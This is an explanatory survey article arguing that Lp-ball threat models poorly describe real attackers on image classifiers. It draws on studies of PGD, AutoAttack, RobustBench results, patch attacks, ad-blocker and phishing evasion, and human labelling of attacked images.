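# Robustness of image classifiers to unforeseen and diverse attackers: why the Lp ball is an inadequate threat model

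## What the Lp threat model assumes

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct answers when someone alters its input to make it fail. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which give a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "stop sign". An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has made to cause a classifier to err. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, cited autonomous cars, face recognition and malware detection as security-critical systems where trained classifiers were starting to be used.

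Whether a classifier counts as robust depends on the threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may do. Most of the literature uses a threat model in which the attacker may change each image by a small amount, as measured by a mathematical distance called an Lp norm.

### Images, classifiers and losses

A colour image is a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). Image files store them as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide them by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1. The two datasets that matter most here are ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Classifiers commonly receive ImageNet photographs at 224 by 224 pixels, or 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. A CIFAR-10 picture is 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 values. Each image is a single point x in a space with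 one dimension for each value.

A classifier is a function with adjustable parameters θ that computes a score for every class and returns the class with the highest score. Training changes θ to reduce the average of a loss L(θ, x, y), which is small when the classifier gives the correct label y for an image x a high probability and large when it does not. The usual choice of loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of that probability.

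An attacker can instead hold θ fixed and change x to increase the same loss. This is easy with a neural network because one backward pass gives the gradient, which measures how fast the loss rises or falls as each pixel value changes.

### Norms and balls

The attacker adds a change δ to the image x, so the classifier receives x + δ. A norm measures the size of δ as a single number. Three norms are common, and they rank changes very differently.

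| Norm | Definition | Every value of a 224 × 224 image changes by 4/255 | One value changes from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | Largest change to any single value | 0.016 | 1 |
| L2 | Square root of the sum of squared changes | 6.1 | 1 |
| L1 | Sum of the absolute changes | 2,361 | 1 |

A slight change to every pixel in an image is small in L∞ but large in L1. Changing one colour value of one pixel from 0 to its maximum of 1 has size 1 in L1, L2 and L∞.

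The Lp ball of radius ε around an image x is the set of all images within distance ε of x in the chosen norm. In the standard threat model, this ball is the perturbation set, the set of altered images the attacker may submit. An L∞ ball is a box in which each value may change by up to ε, regardless of the others. An L2 ball limits the combined size of the changes, so a larger change to one value leaves less room to change the rest. At ε = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the attacker may shift one value by half its range, all 3,072 values by about 2.3 levels out of 255, or anything in between. The L∞ ball usually used for CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255, has corners at an L2 distance of 1.74 from x, well outside that L2 ball, so a test in one norm is no substitute for a test in the other.

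The Lp threat model makes sense only if the radius is small. Mądry and colleagues pointed out that, with pixel values between 0 and 1, an attacker with an L∞ budget above 0.5 can turn any picture into uniform grey, which no classifier could label.

### Adversarial training and PGD

Mądry and colleagues wrote the defender's task as a single optimisation problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

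D is the distribution of images and labels, and S is the set of changes the attacker can make. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the change in S that most increases the loss for a given image and parameters. The outer minimum is the defence, which chooses parameters to minimise the average loss under those worst-case changes. Adversarial training does both at once by training the classifier on attacked images newly generated against its current parameters.

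The simplest way to approximate the inner maximum is the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. One such step cut the accuracy of an ordinary network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, from 99.2% to 6.4% at ε = 0.3. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps and corrects its position after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

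∇ₓL is the gradient, sgn keeps only the signs of its entries, α is the step size, and Π projects any point outside the allowed set onto the nearest point inside it.

Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8 and seven attack steps of size 2, measured on the 0–255 pixel scale. With these settings, a pixel value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. The attack starts from a random point in the ball. If the value is at 127 and raising it increases the loss, the step takes it to 129 and the projection brings it back to 128. If lowering it increases the loss, the step takes it to 125. The attack changes all 3,072 values at once, then computes a new gradient at the new image for the next step. In an L2 ball, the step follows the gradient itself instead of its signs, and the projection shrinks δ as a whole until its length is ε.

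During training, the developer runs this attack on each batch of images, keeps the original labels, and makes one ordinary update to θ using the attacked images. With seven attack steps per update, this takes about eight times as many gradient computations as normal training.

PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst point in the ball, because the loss has many local maxima. The evidence that it comes close enough is experimental. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that the maxima were far apart but had very similar loss values, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. Their CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered test images and 45.8% after a 20-step PGD attack.

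### Accuracy under attack and AutoAttack

That last figure is an accuracy under attack, usually called "robust accuracy" in the literature, which is the share of test images still classified correctly after the attacker has chosen the worst version of each that it can find. It depends on what the attacker knows. Benchmarks usually assume white-box access, where the attacker has the complete model, including its parameters and gradients. A black-box attacker lacks these and has to query the model or prepare adversarial examples on another network in the hope that they transfer. Under seven-step PGD, the network of Mądry and colleagues had an accuracy of 50.0% when the attacker had the network itself, 64.2% when the attacker used an independently trained copy, and 86.0% when the attacker used a copy with ordinary training. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers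 via Lipschitz Training*, give the usual reason for testing in the white-box setting, that it is the most challenging.

Measured robust accuracy also depends on the strength of the attack. Ideally, it would count only images that the network classifies correctly at every point in the perturbation set. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, note that computing this exactly for Lp balls is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. An attack gives only an upper bound, because a better one might break images that survived. On MNIST, the same network's accuracy fell from 93.2% to 89.3% when Mądry and colleagues went from 40 PGD steps and one start to 100 steps and 20 starts.

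Weak attacks had made many published defences look better than they were. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, responded with AutoAttack, which runs four attacks whose settings the user does not have to choose:

- A version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss. It starts with steps of 2ε, and when progress stalls it halves the step size and returns to the best image so far.
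- The same algorithm with a loss built from ratios between class scores, so that multiplying all the scores by a constant has no effect. It aims in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that carries the image across the classifier's decision boundary.
- Square Attack, a black-box method that makes random changes and keeps those that help, using up to 5,000 queries and no gradients.

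AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 deterministic defended models and, for all but one, got a lower accuracy than the original paper reported. The gap for the exception was 0.03 points. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. They recommended AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

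### The RobustBench records in 2026

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that applies AutoAttack to submitted models at fixed radii. It excludes some defences, such as classifiers with random components, because no standard attack reliably measures their robustness. It also accepts results from other attacks, and ranks each model by its lowest accuracy under any of them. The following were the best entries in spring 2026, according to the leaderboard and the model tables that Croce and colleagues distribute with their software.

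| Dataset and ball | Best accuracy under attack | Same model, unaltered images | Undefended reference model, unaltered images | Undefended reference model, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | 73.71% | 93.68% | 94.78% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 84.97% | 95.54% | 94.78% | 0% |
| ImageNet, L∞, 4/255 | 59.68% | 78.62% | 76.52% | 0% |

In the first row, the 2017 method of Mądry and colleagues scores 44.04%, so the record has risen by about 30 points. Much of the recent gain has come with scale. The leading model was trained using 300 million synthetic images, whereas CIFAR-10 itself supplies 50,000. The leaderboard accepts outside attacks because AutoAttack alone can overestimate a model's robustness. The second-placed model scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but a further attack reduced its score to 73.10%.

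Progress on the leaderboard has since slowed or moved elsewhere. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, observed in July 2026 that the leaderboard's newest model dated from 2024. Wang (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, exceeded the ImageNet figure, reaching 71.0% under AutoAttack with a model of about a billion parameters.

The table also understates how much accuracy the defence loses on unaltered images, because the undefended reference models are smaller than the leading robust ones. This is why a robust model can score higher than an undefended one on those images. Bunzel compared each of the 30 robust ImageNet models with an undefended model of the same or closest standard architecture, and found that the robust ones were on average 8.5 points less accurate on unaltered images.

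### Why researchers adopted the ball

Mądry and colleagues wanted S to contain the images that look alike to a person, and they chose the L∞ ball as a natural first version. They named richer notions of similarity as an important direction for later work. Restricting attacks to images that look alike also makes benchmarks easier to run. If every image in the ball still shows the same thing, the original label remains correct for all of them, and nobody has to relabel millions of attacked images by hand. Croce and colleagues say that the customary thresholds rest on the premise that the correct label stays the same throughout the ball.

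The ball is also convenient to search. PGD projects back onto the allowed set after every step, and the projection has a simple formula for L∞ (clip each value of the change) and for L2 (rescale the whole change). No comparable formula exists for a set such as "all photographs of this object from another angle".

Lp balls are also convenient for proofs. A certificate guarantees that no change smaller than some radius can alter the label, whatever algorithm the attacker uses. Khan and colleagues prove a simple example. Suppose the first part of a network stretches distances by at most a factor L near some image, and the second part gives the same answer everywhere within ε of the point it receives. The whole network then gives the same answer within ε/L of the original image. If L is 4 and ε is 1, the certified radius is 0.25. Their own training method checks the stretching factor only at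 sampled points, so they describe their models' robustness as empirical, not certified.

Provable robustness has so far come with a large loss of accuracy. The RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 includes a verified model with a provable accuracy of 32.24%. The same model's accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.4 percentage points. But the model classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly, less than half the figure for the leading entries.

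### Training and testing against the same set

The defender has to choose S before training, and the evaluation uses the same S. Papers seldom present this as an assumption about attackers. Croce and colleagues make it a design rule of RobustBench, whose threat models correspond to those used to train the submitted models. Following a critique by the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, they fault an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, partly for testing models under threat models other than those used in training.

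Testing a network against the same kind and size of perturbation it was trained on is a reasonable way to compare training methods. If a network trained for L∞ changes of 8/255 does badly at 8/255, the method has failed at its intended task, and a test with a different norm or radius would make that failure harder to identify. Current work still follows this convention. The four main models in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) were adversarially trained in the L∞ ball at 4/255, and the study reports their accuracy under PGD and AutoAttack at the same radius. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) uses 8/255 by default for its attacks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and describes AutoAttack as widely considered the most reliable benchmark.

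The score is much weaker as a prediction about security. AutoAttack includes search methods that the defender may not have trained against, such as Square Attack, but all four of its components search the same ball, whose norm and radius the defender knows in advance. The guarantee that Mądry and colleagues derive from a low adversarial loss likewise covers only attacks within S. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small Lp changes "necessary but not sufficient". Rotating the photograph by a few degrees, or covering part of the object with a sticker, normally produces an image outside the ball, and a score of 73.71% inside the ball doesn't measure accuracy on such images.

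## Describing the attackers a deployed classifier meets

A company that deploys an image classifier rarely knows who will try to fool it, or how. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang et al., 2019) describes three gaps between that situation and the usual Lp benchmark.

The defender does not know at training time which attacks the classifier will face. The operator of an upload filter, for example, has to train it before users have tried to get round it. Attackers also have no reason to keep their changes small in any norm. Someone who wants a banned picture to get through can crop it, recolour it or write across it. A deployed classifier also faces many attackers at once, with different aims and tools, so no single attacker's perturbation set describes them all.

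Fixing one shortcoming of the Lp threat model does not fix the others. Testing an L∞-trained network in the L2 ball exposes it to an unfamiliar attack, but the changes to the image are still small. A network trained on rotated photographs has seen changes far outside either ball, but it has not been prepared for stickers. Kaufmann and colleagues address these shortcomings together by averaging accuracy over a distribution of attackers. Choosing that distribution sensibly requires some knowledge of what real attackers want and what limits them.

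### What the attacker has to preserve

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) looks for real situations that fit the rules used in papers on adversarial defences. It distinguishes attackers mainly by whether they must start from a given image and by what the altered image still has to do.

| Attacker's options | Starting image | Requirement on the result | Example |
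|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Given | A person cannot tell it from the original | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | Given | It still shows the same content | Illegal streamer of a pay-per-view match |
| Non-suspicious input | Attacker's choice | It looks like a genuine input | Banned visitor passing cameras and guards |
| Content-constrained input | Attacker's choice | It carries a certain kind of content | Spammer with an advertisement |
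| Unconstrained input | Attacker's choice | None | Thief unlocking a stolen phone |

A streamer wants to show a boxing match to people who have not paid for it. An automated system compares streams with the copyrighted broadcast and may shut down any that match. The streamer has to show this particular fight, but can crop the picture, put a large background around it or film a television screen. Viewers notice these changes but tolerate them, because they are in effect colluding with the streamer. Gilmer and colleagues note that such attacks already happen. In another of their content-preserving cases, someone tries to get compromising pictures of a particular person past a social network's filter. The viewers in this case are bystanders, and the attacker only needs the victim to remain recognisable.

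In the banned visitor case, a group of people on a face-recognition blacklist want to get any one member into a restricted area. The guards do not know the banned faces and check only that everyone's face is visible and that nobody behaves oddly. The group can send any member, in any disguise that passes for a real, uncovered face. Distance from an original image matters little, since the guards never see the undisguised face. If the guards go home, the attackers no longer need to look normal, so their options are unconstrained.

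Spammers often build an image from scratch around the advertisement they want to deliver, so there is no original image. Malware authors can similarly give their program any form that still does its damage. The phone thief has even more freedom, because nobody is watching and the only limit is that the thief must physically present something to the phone's sensors.

As of July 2018, Gilmer and colleagues could not find a compelling case in which the attacker needed a change that nobody could detect. Subtlety often helps, because it makes an attack easier to deny and may keep it working for longer. But an attacker who fails with an invisible change can usually try a visible one or start from a different image. Attacks that require an undetectable change are the only category without an example, and they are also the category that the Lp ball comes closest to describing. By their count, well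 over fifty papers on defences used Lp rules.

Those papers most often cite the example of a stop sign altered to confuse self-driving cars. Other researchers had already fooled classifiers by putting plainly visible stickers on signs. Gilmer and colleagues observe that a vandal could more easily cover the sign with a bag or knock it down. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a self-driving car must cope with a missing sign anyway. Gilmer and colleagues raise a similar objection to adversarial licence plates. A misread plate may only prompt a person to look at the photograph, whereas a clear spray that overexposes the plate would stop that person from reading it too.

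### Who moves first

What a defence has to achieve depends on whether the attacker or the defender moves first. If attackers choose a method without reference to the defender's model, that method produces a fixed distribution of images, which the defender can sample and train on. If the defender moves first, attackers can study the finished classifier and search for its mistakes.

Researchers who study Lp defences generally assume that the defender goes first, but many papers leave this unclear. Several proposed detectors recognised existing adversarial examples but failed when Carlini and David Wagner designed attacks specifically against them. Gilmer and colleagues think clearer rules might have avoided this cycle. Even a detector that fails against such tailored attacks may be useful against an attacker who has not studied it.

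In practice, attackers and defenders often adapt to each other repeatedly. Spammers change their messages, filters change in response, and neither side expects to win for good. Gilmer and colleagues praise a spam classifier by Sculley, Wachman and Brodley, who had noticed spammers deliberately misspelling the words that gave them away and built a classifier that handled this. It would still have made errors in the worst case, but it made sense because the tactic was common at the time.

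Repeated attacks narrow the first of the three gaps but don't close it, because the defender can train on last month's attacks but still lacks next month's. It therefore matters how quickly the defender can update the classifier, as well as how accurate it is on any one day.

### Ad blockers and advertisers

Online advertising is a well-documented contest of this kind. Conventional ad blockers use shared lists of web addresses and pieces of page code that identify advertisements, and publishers respond by changing the code. *AdVersarial* (Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues, 2018) describes how Facebook kept rewriting the code behind its "Sponsored" label so that users saw the same word but blockers searching for it failed. Facebook also hid such labels inside ordinary users' posts so that a blocker reacting to them would remove those posts. About 30% of the 10,000 most popular websites planted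 fake advertisements to detect visitors using a blocker.

Some developers of ad blockers hoped to escape this contest by classifying what the page looks like. Tramèr and colleagues tested seven visual classifiers, some from existing blockers and some built similarly, and evaded all of them. L∞ changes of 2/255 or 4/255 fooled three neural networks that examine separate frames of a page every time. For a detector that examines a screenshot of the whole page, they computed a single pattern from 200 screenshots and tiled it across the page at 99% transparency. The pattern hid every advertisement in their 20 test screenshots from the detector.

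Tramèr and colleagues, replying directly to Gilmer and colleagues, call the small-perturbation threat model "entirely appropriate" for ad blockers that use image classifiers. An ad network needs to get a specific advertisement past the blocker, so it cannot keep drawing new ones until one gets through, and it wants users to notice nothing. Because the blocker runs in the user's browser, the ad network can download the classifier and take its time preparing an attack. Tramèr and colleagues contrast this with CAPTCHAs, the distorted text that websites use to keep out automated visitors. Neural networks can read CAPTCHAs, whose designers, unlike ad networks, have to distort the text without access to the model that will read it.

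This study is a good counterexample to the claim that no attacker needs an imperceptible change, but the researchers made the perturbed advertisements themselves. The contest they documented on live websites was over page code, not pixels. Kaufmann and colleagues cite the study for the claim that advertisers use perturbed pixels to defeat ad blockers, which is more than its evidence supports.

Even in this favourable case, the Lp ball covers only some of the attacks. One of the seven classifiers reduces each image to a short fingerprint that small Lp noise hardly affects, but adding up to three transparent rows or columns to a logo evaded it. A publisher who wants to detect ad blockers can add a page footer that the classifier mistakes for an advertisement. The footer is new, so there is no original image to define an Lp ball around. Attackers also differ in what they control and what they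 want. Publishers can change only the page around the advertisements, ad networks can change only the advertisements themselves, and an ordinary Facebook user could upload a picture that makes the blocker hide someone else's post.

### Stickers and patches

A patch attack changes only a small area of the image, but it can change the pixels there by any amount. The attacker can print the patch as a sticker or poster and place it in front of a camera, without altering the image file. Researchers introduced the idea in 2017 and have since applied it to surveillance cameras, aerial imagery and camera lenses.

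*The Unseen Adversaries* (Kumar and Agarwal, 2026) measured the effect of ten such patches, which other researchers had optimised against three older networks. Kumar and Agarwal added the patches to stored photographs and then added random noise of the kind cameras produce.

| Classifier | Unaltered images | With patch | With patch and impulse noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 76.08% | 29.78% | 1.64% |
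| ResNet-50 | 82.70% | 60.85% | 12.49% |
| ViT-B/16 | 85.10% | 82.68% | 62.84% |

The patches targeted three networks, including ResNet-18 but not ResNet-50. ResNet-50 still lost more than 20 points of accuracy, so an attacker can do damage without access to the model in use. Noise alone would also reduce accuracy, so the patches may not account for the whole loss in the last column. The combination still matters when choosing test attacks, because ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, looks almost immune to the patches until the noise is added.

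Kumar and Agarwal also trained detectors to recognise patched images, using one patch for training and the other nine for testing. Detectors built on features from VGG16, an older convolutional network, worked well on the patch used in training. Those built on features from a vision transformer generalised better to new patches. A developer who compared the two only on patches used in training could therefore choose the detector that does worse on new ones.

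### What evaders do in practice

Laboratory attacks show what is possible, but it is harder to find out what attackers actually do, because successful attackers have no reason to report their methods. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms involving AI, and found no incident that they could trace to adversarial examples or the use of gradients.

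The researchers then obtained data from a security company's phishing detector, a deep-learning system that looks for websites imitating trusted brands to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 phishing pages and sent them to human experts. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found simple tricks that phishers have used for decades.

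This sample contains pages that were sent for review because the detector was uncertain about them. A strong gradient attack could produce a page that the detector accepts with high confidence, and that page would be missing from the sample because nobody would have sent it for review. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may compute gradients, but say they cannot prove it yet.

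Two other cases suggest why attackers might not bother. Facebook's spam filter has four layers, which mix machine learning with other methods, and the outer layers block attacks that depend on sending many queries. The filter does not respond instantly, so a spammer may not learn which message failed or why. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors, the winning team needed only 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing pages. Researchers usually measure an attack's effort by counting queries, which leaves out the time people spend.

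Apruzzese and colleagues also quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who says that the expensive part of cybercrime is building a tool that produces a diverse set of attacks "with no obvious watermarks", not optimising an adversarial example. If he is right, attackers have a commercial reason to vary their methods, since a recurring pattern would help defenders recognise them.

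A much larger study of phishing shows some of that variety. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2024) collected about 451,000 real phishing pages reported between July 2021 and July 2023 and ran them through detectors that compare a page's appearance with known brands. They then examined 1,000 missed pages for each of six detectors. The misses of the four logo-based detectors broke down as follows.

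| Missed page | PhishIntention | Phishpedia | PhishZoo | Involution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logo similar to the genuine one | 44.5% | 26.4% | 64.9% | 24.0% |
| Outdated logo | 15.4% | 19.4% | 0.8% | 10.2% |
| Logo recoloured | 5.2% | 5.8% | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| Logo removed | 4.4% | 8.8% | 3.7% | 4.8% |
| Text added to the page image | 3.6% | 1.3% | 7.9% | 15.3% |
| Other visible differences | 26.9% | 38.3% | 18.2% | 40.9% |

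Visible differences account for most of the misses at three of the four detectors. Some of these differences may be accidental, since a phisher with an outdated logo could be using an old template, but the defender still has to deal with them. When Ji and colleagues added more logos, both old and new, to Phishpedia's reference list, its detection rate for brands on the list rose from 74.5% to 88.0%.

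The first row may include subtler attacks. Many of those logos scored just below the detector's similarity threshold for recognising them, and Ji and colleagues say this could indicate deliberate manipulation. The evidence is weak, because every missed logo must score below the threshold and ordinary near misses would look the same.

A phishing page has to convince a victim who does not see it next to the original. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan and Hao (2024) tested whether pages that evade detection still deceive people. They used 470 participants and two kinds of evasive page: ones they had made and real ones that had got past a working detector. Most of the evasive pages deceived people about as well as ordinary phishing pages did, although some alterations worked less well. Such pages fit the "non-suspicious input" category much better than the indistinguishable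 one.

Simple image changes get past content moderation services at very different rates. In *Old Tricks, New Models*, Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026) applied basic changes to colour, sharpness or noise to images that commercial services had flagged as unsafe, without knowledge of the models. Among the fixed colour changes, the share of flagged images that then passed ranged from under 1% to 44%, depending on the change and the service. For one service and one change, the share was 8% in one collection of images and 35% in another. The result of any one test would have been a poor guide to the others, though the tests don't show how often users try such changes.

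Other areas of security have similar debates about gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that gradient-based attacks are impractical against network intrusion detectors because outsiders can neither see nor query the model. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) offers a reasonable counterargument that an attacker could approximate a gradient search, though less efficiently, by repeatedly making random changes and keeping the best.

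Whether attackers use gradients is separate from whether they stay inside an Lp ball. Square Attack, for example, uses no gradients but stays inside the ball. A defender can also use gradients to find the worst crop or recolouring that an attacker might reach by trial and error. For this reason, Kaufmann and colleagues give their simulated attackers full access to the model but don't require the changes to be small in pixel space.

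### What a simple game can support

According to a 2018 critique by Gilmer and colleagues, Ian Goodfellow and his co-authors on an early adversarial examples paper meant the Lp ball as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that solutions would generalise. Goodfellow, who also co-wrote the critique, adds in a footnote that work on small perturbations can be useful basic research if it reveals something fundamental about neural networks, and that it may later help with security.

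This is a fair defence of the research. A field needs problems on which groups can compare results, and small perturbations did expose a surprising weakness in networks that otherwise performed well. But the defence depends on solutions carrying over to other attacks. In 2018 they did not seem to, according to Gilmer and colleagues, because the best methods optimised the Lp score directly.

They gave a small demonstration with the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had broken within its L∞ ball of radius 0.3. They changed the background of each image freely but left the digit and a two-pixel margin around it untouched. The digits remained legible, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a random line across the image also caused errors. This required no access to the model, and the median number of attempts before an error was six.

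A high Lp score therefore does not show that a deployed filter is hard to evade. It shows that one model is more secure than another only if the attackers are confined to the ball. Some attackers can succeed without altering an image. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits an ordinary image and hopes that the classifier gets it wrong. Adversarial training often makes this attack more likely to succeed, because it lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

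Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors about how much weight to give those ordinary errors. An attacker can exploit a rare error if it is easy to find and repeat, so the frequency of errors on a standard test set may matter little. He preferred to weight accuracy on unaltered images and accuracy under attack by how often an attacker is likely to be present. Suppose a defence lowers the first by *a* points and raises the second by *b* points. It improves overall accuracy only if attackers supply more than *a*/(*a* + *b*) of the inputs. With the average loss of 8.5 points that Bunzel found on ImageNet and a hypothetical gain of 50, the threshold is about 15%. For one defence discussed in the critique, it was 7.1%.

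That calculation still assumes that the attackers use the attack used in the test. Gilmer and colleagues ask researchers who make security claims to name at least one real system and say what its attackers can do, including which images they can start from. Someone defending a social network against trolls, for example, should treat any illicit image as a possible starting point, since a troll whose first image is blocked can upload another.

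## Checking which images the Lp ball includes and leaves out

Mądry and colleagues meant the Lp ball to contain images that look alike to a person, but it leaves out many altered images whose label clearly stays the same. It also includes some images that people would label differently, and a robustness test can count a classifier's correct answers on those images as errors.

### Harmless changes outside the ball

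The distances are easy to work out for a simple image of CIFAR-10 size, 32 by 32 pixels, whose left half is dark grey (0.25 in every colour channel) and whose right half is light grey (0.75). The usual radii for CIFAR-10 are 8/255, or 0.031, in L∞ and 0.5 in L2.

| Change | L∞ distance | Multiple of L∞ radius | L2 distance | Multiple of L2 radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift by one pixel | 0.50 | 15.9 | 4.9 | 9.8 |
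| Rotation by 1° | 0.14 | 4.3 | 0.79 | 1.6 |
| Rotation by 5° | 0.50 | 15.9 | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| Brightening by 10/255 | 0.039 | 1.25 | 2.2 | 4.3 |

A shift to the right turns one column of 32 pixels from light to dark. That changes 96 values by 0.5 each, so the L2 distance is 0.5 × √96 = 4.9. Brightening adds 10/255 to all 3,072 values, so the L2 distance is (10/255) × √3072 = 2.2. The rotation figures assume bilinear interpolation, which blends the nearest pixels in the old image to compute each new pixel.

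These distances depend on contrast. The one-pixel shift would stay inside both balls only if the two greys differed by at most 8 levels out of 255. A shift can also leave both balls when the picture has no sharp edge. If the picture fades evenly from black on the left to white on the right, a one-pixel shift changes nearly every value by 8.2 levels. This puts the shifted picture just outside the L∞ ball and at 3.5 times the L2 radius.

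Rotating and shifting a photograph can move it far outside the usual Lp ball. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, measured two slightly rotated and shifted CIFAR-10 images, a dog that a network classified as a cat and a horse that it classified as a truck. Each was at least 15.83 from its original in L2 and at least 0.87 in L∞. Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, scaled, rotated and shifted every image in the CIFAR-10 test set, and none of the results fell within the usual Lp threat models.

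Classifiers do fail on such images. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, tried combinations of rotations up to 30° and shifts up to about 10% of the image's width and height. Choosing the worst combination for each image reduced an ordinary network's accuracy from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10 and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet.

### Equal distances that look different

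A larger ball would include more of these harmless changes, but also changes that people find far more disruptive. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, tested how well norms match what people notice. Their 42 participants increased a change to a photograph step by step and stopped when they could just see a difference. If a norm matched perception, all these just-noticeable images would be about the same distance from the original, measured by that norm.

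For a photograph of a macaw, the median L2 distance at which people spotted the difference was 4.1 for noise made with PGD and 17.3 for a change that moved every pixel value towards mid-grey (both on the 0–1 pixel scale). People therefore spotted the noise at about a quarter of the distance needed for the grey shift.

Every Lp norm gives two changes the same size if they alter the same number of values by the same amount, even when people notice one more easily than the other. Sen and colleagues altered 288 red values in a photograph of a cat, either scattered across the picture or concentrated around the eyes. The median participant noticed the change around the eyes when the values changed by 37 levels out of 255, but noticed the scattered change only at 62.

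The L3 norm came closest to the participants' judgements, though it still varied considerably. Structural similarity, a standard measure of image quality, also failed to match them, as did distance between a neural network's internal features. The study is limited as evidence about labels because participants could look back at the original, which a content moderator or phishing victim usually cannot do, and because noticing a change is not the same as seeing a different object.

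Sharif and colleagues directly tested how 399 participants labeled images. They made two altered versions of each image at similar distances from the original. One was an ordinary adversarial example, and the other was meant to mislead people as well as the network. Each participant saw only one version of the images and chose among ten labels.

| Size of change | Dataset | People's accuracy, unaltered | Ordinary adversarial example | Version meant to mislead people |
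|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5% of pixels | MNIST | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 distance of 6 | CIFAR-10 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞ distance of 0.1 | CIFAR-10 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

A team member edited the misleading digits by hand. For CIFAR-10, the researchers used a gradient attack to make both versions, steering one towards high structural similarity with the original and the other towards low similarity. The distance alone therefore did not determine whether people could still recognise the object.

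The CIFAR-10 distances in this study are about three times today's usual radii in L∞ and twelve times in L2. Sharif and colleagues accept that a smaller threshold might make it impossible to fool people. But it would also exclude more harmless changes. An L2 ball around the two-grey picture must have a radius of 4.9 to include a one-pixel shift, which is not far below the distance of 6 at which people's accuracy fell to 57%.

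### Mislabelled images at the usual radius

Even the usual L∞ radius of 8/255 is too large for some CIFAR-10 images. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained the model that holds the CIFAR-10 record of 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then labelled each of the 2,629 attacked test images that the model got wrong.

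The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, and the researchers describe some as clear pictures of the wrong class. The others no longer showed any clear object.

The three people averaged about 64% on the 2,629 attacked images. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that these people would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, and so estimated human accuracy on the whole attacked test set at 90.46%. Separately, they fitted curves to the results of many training runs and predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90% however much computing power and data developers used.

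The two estimates agree strikingly well, but the human figure comes from three raters who all worked on the project. The images they saw were made to fool one particular network, so the figure does not measure how well people would do against an attack aimed at them. Some of the lost accuracy may be due to the difficulty of recognising objects in 32-by-32-pixel images, but the same people did 25% worse on the attacked images than on the originals, so small size alone cannot explain the result.

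Removing the 727 invalid images raises the model's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. Invalid images probably become a bigger problem as defences improve. An attack can fool an undefended network with patterns that mean nothing to people, whereas a robust network may change its answer only when the picture starts to resemble another class. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier ImageNet work that found attacks on robust networks more likely to fool people too.

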